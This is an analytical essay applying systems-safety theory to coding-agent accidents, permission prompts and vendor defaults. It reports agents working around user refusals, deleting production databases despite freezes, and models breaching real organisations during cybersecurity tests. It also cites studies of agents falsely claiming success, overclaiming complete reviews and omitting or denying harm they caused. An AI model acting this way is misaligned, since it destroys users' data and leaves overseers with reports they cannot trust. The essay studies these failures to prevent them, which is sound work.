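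The same problem affects standing permissions, which stop the harness from asking again about a kind of command. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands. Very few of these users had allowed every command, but many had allowed any command that starts with a programming language such as Python. Python can delete files, read tokens and send requests to a hosting company, so Anthropic considers such a rule nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A user who wrote the rule may think of it as permission to run tests.

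Refusing one action may not stop an agent from reaching the same result. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex agent while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often look for another way after a refusal, and users usually want them to. The agent at PocketOS likewise found a way around the credential mismatch.

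### How often users read before approving

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, so a user who reads every prompt can have almost the same approval rate as one who approves everything without reading.

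In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

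Anthropic published this result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, and people may read more carefully when they do. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

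Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge because users can compare them directly with what they wanted, whereas they first have to work out what a command does. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Grigorev's agent was in this mode when it created duplicates of his servers.

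Developers' own reports match the usage data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents about seven kinds of action, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets and least careful about letting it use the internet, outside APIs or connected tools. Deleting a volume through Railway's API falls in the group they were least careful about.

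Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were about as likely as the others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). Code review can't catch a deletion like Crane's, which leaves no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, which would at least show them afterwards what the agent had reached.

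Hearing about accidents did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey can't establish that news of accidents makes people careless, since developers who hand over more work may also follow the news more closely. Its participants were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that looked careless, duplicated or automated. Still, the finding gives little reason to hope that publicity about PocketOS will teach users to read their prompts.

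### What users think they know

Confidence may be part of the explanation. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 18 people, almost half described only partial understanding or none. The two groups answered different kinds of question, and it is easier to claim full understanding in a survey than to defend it in an interview. One interviewee said they understood only the output and what they could observe. Another understood machine learning in general but was unsure what the editor was doing behind the scenes.

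Practitioners mostly learned about an agent by looking at what it had done. About 74% reviewed its changes by hand, and 67% read its reasoning or logs. These checks cover the agent's past actions, but its reach is what it could do next. If an agent has never used a token, its past actions don't show that it could. Crane could have reviewed a year of tidy changes to staging without learning anything about the domain token.

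Users were less confident in their answers about permission prompts. Just under half of those who answered the permission questions believed they read requests carefully, and a third skimmed them. A fifth approved by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. Since people tend to overstate their diligence, the true figures are probably worse.

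Users might still be sensible to approve actions automatically, because hundreds of prompts a day would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of checking every step. This works for the problems they meet most. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% named a misunderstood task as a reason to intervene, and only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

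Watching an agent works when the user has time to object. A bad design takes many minutes to write, so the user can stop the agent halfway. Crane's agent needed only one request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out before anyone could have read the line on the screen.

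## What do vendors get wrong about how their agents are used?

Nobody at Cursor or Anthropic was in a position to stop Crane's agent during those nine seconds. A vendor does its controlling earlier, when it chooses the default settings, decides which commands need permission and writes the warnings. Each choice applies to every customer at once, so the system the vendor controls is a population of customers, and its process model has to describe them:

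- who the users are, and whether they can read a shell command;
- what they connect the agent to, and how much of it is live;
- which permission mode they run, and how long they leave the agent alone;
- which safeguards they switch off;
- whether they keep backups that the agent can't reach.

A vendor can have accurate figures for each way customers use its agent and still misjudge the customers who lose data, because an accident needs several conditions at once. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions bypass permission requests from the start. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, accounted for 21% of sessions by April 2026. The figures come from different samples, but if they described the same sessions, the share with both features could be anything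 from zero to 21%, and would be about 5% if the two were unrelated. The danger is small if people bypass permission requests mainly for throwaway experiments, but large if they do it mainly to get a deployment finished. Anthropic's own records may show which is the case, but the two percentages alone can't.

### Where the vendor's picture comes from

Engineers make their first assumptions about customers before there are any to observe. Replit's shared database, for instance, suited someone building a prototype. People rarely write such assumptions down, which makes them hard to check later. Leveson wants engineers to record the assumptions behind a safety analysis where others can find them, so that someone can notice when they stop being true.

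Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practitioners' records, observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. A model might pass every test of its judgement about deletions and still wipe a customer's disk, because no test environment contained a stray token like Crane's. Companies also learn from their own staff, who are not typical customers. By default, Anthropic's employees use auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. They can probably judge the agent's habits better than most people who buy it.

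Telemetry, the usage data that a product sends back, covers far more people. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 users but acknowledges that it does not observe real-world outcomes. Its strictest measure of success requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or committed code. A session could meet that standard even if the agent had also emptied a database table and nobody noticed until later. The study excludes non-interactive sessions, in which a script typically starts the agent and nobody may be watching. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and a wrong assumption about supervision would matter most there.

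Telemetry can also arrive too late to help the affected customer. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied Leveson's methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act.

Customers file support tickets only after they notice the damage, and they first contact whichever company can undo it. Crane needed an answer from Railway, and Grigorev got his data back from AWS, although their agents came from other companies. Public complaints get more attention when the customer has an audience. Lemkin's posts about Replit made international news, while a user who described a similar loss on Replit's own forum got far less attention. Customers have little reason to report a deletion that failed, so near misses seldom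 lead to a ticket or a complaint.

### What vendors assume and what their data show

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on how people use Claude Code, so its assumptions are relatively easy to check. Mismatches between those assumptions and actual use are not evidence that Anthropic understands how its agent is used less well than other vendors do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the original default permissions "purposefully conservative", because the agent asked before every file write and shell command. That design works only if the user is present and reads the requests. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to bypass permissions only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. In another guide, Anthropic says isolation matters most when the agent asks less often or runs unattended, and leaves the choice of method to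 the reader. The table's figure for unattended work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

| Subject | What the default or the documentation assumes | What Anthropic's usage data show |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The user judges each command | Users approve 97% of requests, and 62% have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| Isolation | Bypass mode runs only where the agent can do no damage | A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, with no figure for how many are isolated |
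| Attendance | The user is there to answer | The longest stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months |
| Users | Readers can choose and set up a container | Management, sales and legal are the fastest-growing occupations outside software |

The second row is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's assumption would be correct if all the sessions in bypass mode ran in sealed containers, but Anthropic itself describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. It also reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, towards bypassing the checks entirely. People who bypass the checks to save effort are unlikely to set up a container first, and Grigorev had not set one up.

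*Claude Code's 5 Permission Modes*, a post on the personal blog cmaven, describes two accidents from late 2025. In one, the agent tried to delete a computer's system folders, and in the other it included the user's home directory in a cleanup. The blogger blames both on using bypass mode without isolation, but this diagnosis is second-hand and may be wrong. Claude Code now checks for such deletions even in bypass mode, and by default it asks the user or refuses. The check covers commands that remove important folders, so it would not stop the agent from deleting a database through a hosting company's API. Anthropic has also added a setting that turns the check off, for environments whose contents the user can do without.

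The figure for unattended work describes extreme cases. In a typical session the user writes about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions. Anthropic's original picture may therefore still fit most sessions, but it misses the ones where nobody would see a mistake in time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience. The unattended stretches lengthened smoothly across several model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

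Anthropic found that 29% of code-producing sessions by people outside software met the strict standard of success, not far below the 34% for people in software jobs. But a user can finish a task without knowing what the agent could have accessed along the way. Anthropic also found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A careful user may therefore make every decision about a new feature and still let the agent choose a command that endangers the database.

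Auto mode relies on customers keeping only suitable credentials in a project's `.env` file, because by default it lets the agent read that file and send the credentials to the services they belong to. A separate rule forbids deleting a database or similar resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, but it protects the customer only if the reviewing model recognises the deletion.

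### When one part changes and the rest does not

Leveson borrows the term *asynchronous evolution* from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat for cases where one part of a system changes without the changes this requires in other parts. The pacemaker is an example, because its patients came to include children while its safety controls were still designed for adults. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's software for measuring motion, which relied on an assumption that the new trajectory violated. Controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998 partly because nobody had told the operators that a procedure now worked differently.

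Software companies have let agents use many interfaces that they built for human developers. Railway's API deleted a volume as soon as it received a request with a valid token, which suits a programmer who has looked up the operation and knows which project the volume belongs to. Prisma's protection against wiping a real database was a warning in its documentation, which works if the person typing the database address has read it. Both products worked as their designers intended, but agents were now using them instead of people.

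Programs called such interfaces long before coding agents existed, but they sent requests that a programmer had written and perhaps tested. An agent composes its requests on the spot, for a situation that no one has tested. People also wiped production databases by hand before agents existed, which suggests that these interfaces were already risky and that agents have made the risk harder to ignore.

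Approval prompts became outdated in a similar way. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, on Anthropic's blog, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, starting with individual and small-team plans. In the terminal, a prompt about deleting an important folder now has a two-minute countdown in auto mode. If nobody answers, the harness refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work. The designers evidently no longer assume that somebody is at the keyboard.

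After a vendor corrects a default, its customers may still believe the old one applies. The mode in which a Claude Code session starts now depends on the version, the interface and several settings files, and in some versions on the customer's plan. Someone who learned in 2025 that the agent asks before running a command may therefore be wrong today. Anthropic shows a notice only the first time the new default applies, and a user can easily miss or forget it.

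Small changes by customers can also add up without anyone reviewing their combined effect. As of June 2026, the share of command-line users with a standing rule that allows certain shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule may look reasonable to the person who adds it. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that AI companies' public safety frameworks describe the controls that enforce rules, such as lists of permitted commands, but do not name who writes and revises those rules. Companies may have such people without mentioning them. If there are no such people, nobody is responsible for noticing that the rules have drifted.

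### A developer that misjudged its own tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had made such a mistake while using its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

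Staff believed the tests were cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left access open. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not to deliberate attempts by the models to escape.

What the models believed is less certain. A model in such an evaluation is supposed to attack systems that stand in for real ones. In a sealed environment, anything it can reach is part of the exercise, so a model that accepted the staff's assumption would have treated a real company as part of the test. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with this, but also with a model that noticed signs of a real target and carried on, since an agent can do that without trying to escape.

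The staff's false belief lasted because they saw nothing that contradicted it. The earliest breaches happened in April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic searched for breaches only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. According to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic looked specifically for signs that models could get online from inside the tests. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that six of the 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's transcripts had contained the evidence for months, so it was available in Dekker's sense,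 but nobody had observed it. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the organisations.

Anthropic knew more about its models than any customer does, but that did not help because its mistake was about the environment the models ran in. Customers who use bypass mode in a container also rely on isolation, and they usually don't have anything like Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts to search afterwards.

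### Whose responsibility is it?

Vendors can answer that customers are responsible for permissions and backups. Anthropic comes close to saying so in a dialog that asks users to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The dialog appears the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled. Anthropic also recommends that customers review high-stakes production changes themselves. Amazon used similar reasoning when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error.

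There are good arguments for the vendors' defence. The customer supplies the credentials and chooses the agent's mode, and often only the customer knows which database matters. A vendor can't see whether a copy of that database exists in another company's storage. An agent that refused to touch anything valuable would be useless for much of the work people buy it to do.

Jarmak uses the section heading "Assign responsibility only where control exists." In Leveson's terms, control requires both a way to act and an accurate understanding to act on. By this test, customers can readily be held responsible for keeping their own backups, as Crane's case showed, because they can keep a copy with a second company without knowing anything about agents. The same isn't true of a host's built-in backups, because only the host decides whether they survive the deletion of the volume.

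Permission requests are a weaker defense for vendors. Users can refuse a command, but the vendor decides when to ask and what the request shows. Most testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved a dangerous command, so a vendor that knows this result can't reasonably treat approval as proof that the user understood the command. The conservative default probably made things worse for some customers, because the constant requests gave them a reason to bypass the checks. Anthropic in effect accepted part of this argument when it changed the default. It still advises users to review changes to production, but that works only if they know the agent is about to touch production, and Crane did not.

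The dialog that asks users to accept responsibility is weak evidence of what they know. Once someone accepts, Claude Code records the answer and doesn't ask again in later sessions. An organisation can also record the acceptance centrally, so an employee may never see the dialog. The acceptance might help settle who pays for a lost database, but it does little to prevent the next loss, and preventing losses is the purpose of a CAST analysis.

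Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that calling a consequence unintended shows only that nobody anticipated it, not that nobody could have. The same objection applies to a vendor that claims it could not have foreseen how customers would use its product. To demonstrate, the researchers used a language model to help apply a modified version of Leveson's hazard analysis to a simple app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2, and the researchers merged them into 50.

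The exercise shows that listing hazards has become easy, but it does not show that a developer would have picked out the important ones before an accident. The researchers used an illustrative example, so they had no later accidents to check the list against. Vendors can least credibly claim surprise when they have already published a warning. Anthropic cannot claim surprise that some people run bypass mode outside a container, because it tells them not to.

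The defence is also stronger for some customers than for others. A company with administrators can disable bypass mode for everyone through its central settings, so it's fair to expect it to. But a lawyer who uses the agent to check a folder of contracts for missing clauses may not know what a container is. Anthropic gives both the same advice, and the lawyer belongs to one of the groups whose use is growing fastest.

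## How does one party's false belief feed another's?

The agent, the user and the vendor each act on beliefs about the customer's system, including beliefs about the other two parties. A user needs to know what the agent has done, and the agent needs to know what the user has allowed. Leveson considers a controller's process model correct only if it matches both the system and the models other controllers are using. In two of the accidents she analyses, people did their own jobs more or less as they understood them but were wrong about what their colleagues were doing.

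### Milstar and the Black Hawks

In 1999 an engineer preparing the load tape for the Milstar launch typed a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The constant belonged to a filter on the rocket's roll rate, and with the wrong value the flight software took the roll to be zero. Several groups might have caught the error:

- The engineer who had designed the constant compared two paper lists, which used different number formats, and signed them off. He did not know that a colleague had typed the values by hand.
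- Quality assurance staff checked that the sign-off report had the proper signatures.
- The contractor's test laboratory ran the flight software with a simulation file, which held the correct value.
- An independent company's Denver office tested the software with default constants, and its Cleveland office checked the design, which was right.

The laboratory and the Denver office could both have tested the real values, but their staff didn't think they could. A week before launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed that the roll rates looked far too low and left the designers a voicemail. The designers decided the new tape explained the change and did not ask to see the readings. On launch day, another engineer checked the gyroscopes with a program that used the default constants, so the check found nothing wrong.

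In the second accident, in 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. An Air Force radar aircraft was supposed to track friendly aircraft there. Its surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking aircraft in his area too. Air Force regulations made surveillance responsible for unidentified aircraft throughout the zone, so his belief largely matched the rule but not what she was doing. The crew testified under threat of court-martial, which makes the details less certain.

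The helicopter pilots had reported that they were flying to "Lima", and they also wrongly thought the radar crew was following them by such code names. The controller who took their report did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up, so he believed they were near the edge of the zone when they were deep inside it.

Leveson adopts Leplat's idea that accidents tend to happen where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet. Leplat's example is a steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. PocketOS's database was at a similar boundary, because Crane relied on Railway to limit what his token could do, while Railway's design depended on customers to choose a narrow token and guard it.

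### The agent's report as the user's sensor

A user who doesn't follow every step learns about the system mainly from the agent's report, so a mistake in the report becomes a mistake in the user's process model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its code threw away every batch of SQL, because each one began with a comment.

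To find out how common this is, the researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They took one report from each session that had one and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done. Of the 435 reports about work, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim may still be true, so fewer than 37% of the reports may have contained a falsehood.

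Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. Sorting out such a problem took on average 4.3 more turns from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. The study can't show what happened when nobody challenged a claim.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents had done what they reported. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they admitted the gap 152 times, did not mention it 213 times and falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, so 80% of the incomplete reviews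 misled the reader.

Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 8 of 82, but didn't mention the gap in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Agents may skim more in a file review than in a repair, so the 80% shouldn't be applied to other work. The researchers also used a language model to classify the reports, although it had an exact list of the files each agent had seen.

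A report can also mislead by giving too little detail. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested readers on 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record answered 92.7%, and readers with only the agent's reports answered 52.0%. When a report fell short, it had most often mentioned the matter without enough detail, which was also the trouble with "Lima". The agents answered 93.6% of the questions when asked, so a user could get most of the missing information by asking, but would have to suspect a problem first.

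Agents' reports of failure seem to deserve more trust than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work was wrong. But an agent can also overstate a failure, as the Replit agent did when it wrongly called its deletion permanent.

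An agent's claims of success are less reliable when it fails more often. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave three agent set-ups 75 attempts each at robot-control tasks and compared their claims with an independent check. They claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. The first set-up failed 20 times and made 3 false claims and 54 true ones, so 95% of its claims were true. The second failed 38 times and made 13 false claims and 36 true ones, so 73% were true. An agent whose reports were reliable on easy tasks can therefore mislead a user who starts giving it harder ones, even if it claims success in the same share of its failures.

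One reason for the false reports is that the agent gets feedback on some mistakes but not others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in a business-management system, and it almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. A wrong field name produced an error message, but an order that broke company policy went through without one. The agent knew that its code had run, and told the user that the job was done. A user who trusted that report would then share the agent's false belief.

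### Approval and silence

The agent in turn learns what the user wants from the user's answers, so an error can pass from the agent to the user and back. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a backup script that has the wrong password and so writes an empty file, but the script still signals success. The agent reports that the backup is ready and asks whether to drop the old table. The user approves because they believe there is a backup, and the agent drops the table because the user approved, though neither has opened the file. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` was much like this, because he was agreeing with the agent's own argument about what the state file contained.

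An approval can give an agent authority to act, but it contains very little information about the system. Anthropic's approval rates, about 97% for users' permission requests in general and 86.4% for the dangerous command in its experiment, allow a rough estimate. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a deletion would hit production, and the user approves it. By Bayes' rule the chance becomes

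(0.1 × 0.864) ÷ (0.1 × 0.864 + 0.9 × 0.97) ≈ 0.09

The approval has reduced the risk from 10% to 9%. The result is approximate because the two rates come from different groups of people, but an agent that treats an approval as confirmation that its beliefs are correct is badly overconfident.

Silence is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The Army helicopters over Iraq had been transmitting the wrong identification code for months. The radar crews knew this but never corrected the helicopter pilots, who had no sign of a problem. The surveillance officer once placed an arrow on a senior colleague's screen to ask about a helicopter symbol that had lost its track. The colleague did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

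A user who lets three unauthorised edits pass may be tolerating them or may not have seen them, and the agent's context is the same either way. Even a reply can be ambiguous, as "continue" was in Wang and colleagues' email experiment. A harness can settle some of these cases by rule. Claude Code's harness, for example, treats an unanswered prompt about deleting an important folder as a refusal.

### Documentation, and what returns to the vendor

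Leveson says aircraft manufacturers must tell customers what operating conditions their safety analysis assumes. When a document leaves out something like this, everyone who relies on it is affected. The F-15 pilots over Iraq, for example, had new jam-resistant radios and a list of the aircraft types that needed an older radio mode. The list omitted the Black Hawks, which needed that mode, so the helicopters could not hear the fighters' broadcasts.

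Gaps in a vendor's documentation can give both agents and users false beliefs. At Replit, the agent lacked the right documentation and passed its false belief about rollback on to Lemkin. At Railway, the page for creating tokens left out information, and Crane made his own assumption.

Users' false beliefs can hide the need for a safeguard from the vendor. A customer who thinks the agent will obey a written freeze has no reason to ask for a lock that enforces it, so the vendor sees little demand for one until an agent breaks a freeze.

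The agent's reports reach the vendor too. Yang and colleagues warn that confident closing language can sway the language models that grade agents' work. A vendor that trains on those grades may reward claims of success and get more false ones. They cite a system in which a model simulating an agent's environment learned to write assurances of success into its output, which raised its grades without making it more accurate. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now measures false completion claims and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without checking them.

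### Mode confusion

For decades, aviation researchers have studied mode confusion, a special case of mismatched models in which the automation is in a different mode from the one the pilot thinks it is in. The same control can do different things in different modes, such as one for climbing and one for holding an altitude. One pilot's false belief about the other can cause mode confusion. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, one pilot had switched off his flight director, an aid that guides the pilot's steering, and assumed the other had done the same. The other flight director was still on, so the aircraft entered a descent mode that did not control its speed as they expected.

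Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses a milder case from a NASA simulator study. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet the autopilot entered its levelling-off mode by itself and disarmed the capture function, since that mode had taken over the job. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain stepped in. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said. This was a second false belief, because the capture function had armed and then disarmed itself. The only warning that it had disarmed was a small display window going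 blank.

Rushby's method finds such traps without waiting for a pilot to fall into one:

1. Describe the machine as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and rules for how each event moves it from one to another.
2. Describe a plausible operator's model in the same way, using training materials or the advice of experts.
3. Write down what it means for the two to agree.
4. Have a program start both together and try the events in every order, until it finds a state where they disagree or has covered every state they can reach.

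In the pilot's model of the autopilot, capture turns on when the pilot arms it and off when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. This model agrees with the machine if the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the machine has capture armed or is levelling off. The agreement breaks when three events happen in this order: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb rate. When the aircraft nears the altitude, the machine disarms capture but starts levelling off, so the models still agree. When the pilot selects the new climb rate, the machine stops levelling off and capture stays disarmed, but the pilot still believes it is on.

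Rushby argues that a plausible mental model of a pilot is enough for finding flaws, even though nobody can read a real pilot's. A program can search every combination of states in a simplified machine and pilot, whereas test pilots in a simulator cover only a few. The search raises some false alarms because the simplified rules allow sequences that could never happen in flight. Rushby says he does not know whether his rules match the real autopilot.

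*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this kind of work. Another version of the method also includes the display and the manual in the comparison, and checks whether a user who knows only what they contain can do each task correctly. That version suits coding agents well, since a user may understand the manual perfectly and still lack a fact they need.

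### A freeze as two state machines

The method is simple enough to apply by hand to a freeze like Lemkin's. In the user's model, the project has an unfrozen mode, in which the agent can change the database, and a frozen mode, in which it can't. In the actual system, the freeze is a sentence in the agent's context, and the harness runs every command whether or not that sentence is there.

The project starts unfrozen. When the user declares a freeze, the user believes the project is frozen, and the sentence declaring the freeze enters the agent's context. Lifting the freeze reverses both changes. Compaction can drop the sentence from the context without the user seeing it, so the user still believes the project is frozen. The user's model and the agent's agree if the agent would run a deletion exactly when the user thinks it could.

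| User's mode | Freeze sentence in context | User expects a deletion to | Machine would | Agreement | How the state arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfrozen | No | Run | Run it | Yes | Start |
| Frozen | Yes | Fail | Run it | **No (first disagreement)** | User declares a freeze |
| Frozen | No | Fail | Run it | No | User declares a freeze, then compaction drops it |
| Unfrozen | Yes | Run | Run it | Yes | Cannot arise under these rules |

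The freeze alone is enough to make the models differ. The user enters the dangerous state by trying to make the project safe, and nothing on the screen shows it. The difference can then last for days, until the agent issues a destructive command.

One could object that this treats the agent as if it might do anything, when agents usually obey such instructions. If the machine includes an agent that always obeys a freeze it can see, the second row becomes an agreement and the first disagreement moves to the third row, after a compaction the user doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues' agents behaved roughly like this, although some broke the instruction while it was still in their context.

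If an obedient agent takes a code freeze literally, as Lemkin's may have, its frozen mode covers code but not data. The first disagreement is then back in the second row, right after the user declares the freeze, even though this agent has not forgotten anything.

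## Did the agents hold false beliefs, or did they know the rules and break them?

An agent can break a code freeze because it has forgotten the instruction, because it reads "code freeze" too literally, or because it remembers and understands the freeze and goes ahead anyway. Forgetting and misreading are faults in the process model, the agent's picture of the system. Going ahead anyway is a fault in what Leveson calls the control algorithm, the procedure by which a controller uses its goals and process model to choose an action. A rival explanation of the accidents is therefore that the agents knew enough and chose badly.

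The invented agent that was 98% sure it had a test database could have made two different mistakes. If the evidence supported only 50% confidence, its process model was wrong. Even if 98% was justified, deleting the database without the three-minute check was a bad choice. Better feedback would correct the estimate, but it would not help an agent that accepts a 2% risk. That agent needs different training or instructions, or a barrier that stops the command.

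An experimenter can distinguish a false belief from deliberate rule-breaking by changing only what an agent knows. If the agent does less harm after being given a fact, it probably didn't know that fact before. Nobody can run this test on the original sessions at Replit or PocketOS, so most discussion of them relies on what the agents said afterwards.

### Why a confession can't settle it

The Replit agent told Lemkin that it "panicked", which sounds like it made a bad choice that it knew was wrong. The PocketOS agent told Crane that it had guessed, which sounds like it held a false belief, but it also admitted breaking its rules.

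When an agent explains an accident, its context already includes the damage and usually an angry question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models had to pick out the answer that a teenager had written. After learning the right answer, the models blamed the text or the set-up for their errors in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. The paper concludes that these explanations are better read as plausible writing than as a record of how the model reached its answer. An agent with the same tendency would confess to poor judgement even when its circumstances had misled it.

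Models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists this among its reasons for doubting that self-explanations reveal the true causes of a decision. Lemkin wanted an admission, which may be why the agent gave him one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls the faithfulness of explanations an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can disagree.

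However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that models' explanations contain information about how they decide. In its experiments, some models predicted the behaviour of others, with and without the others' explanations. The explanations corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions, so nearly two thirds stayed wrong even at the top of that range. An agent's confession is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test, but it can't establish by itself whether the agent held a false belief or knowingly broke a rule.

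Many agents don't confess. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and checked what the agents wrote at the end. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

### Rebuilding an incident beside a control

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the email-deletion experiment, treat an incident report as a claim that some hazard in the environment, such as a database that testing shares with the live site, caused the incident. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, tests the claim by running agents in two offline copies of the situation. One copy contains the hazard. The other, the matched control, removes only the hazard and keeps the task and whatever makes the harmful step attractive.

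Language-model agents do most of the work:

1. They searched for reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. They compared each with the most detailed source available, corrected 76 and found two that their sources contradicted. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, while the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.
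2. They wrote down the claim in each selected report: the task, the environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm.
3. They built the two copies from the report and its primary sources, with neutral defaults for missing details.
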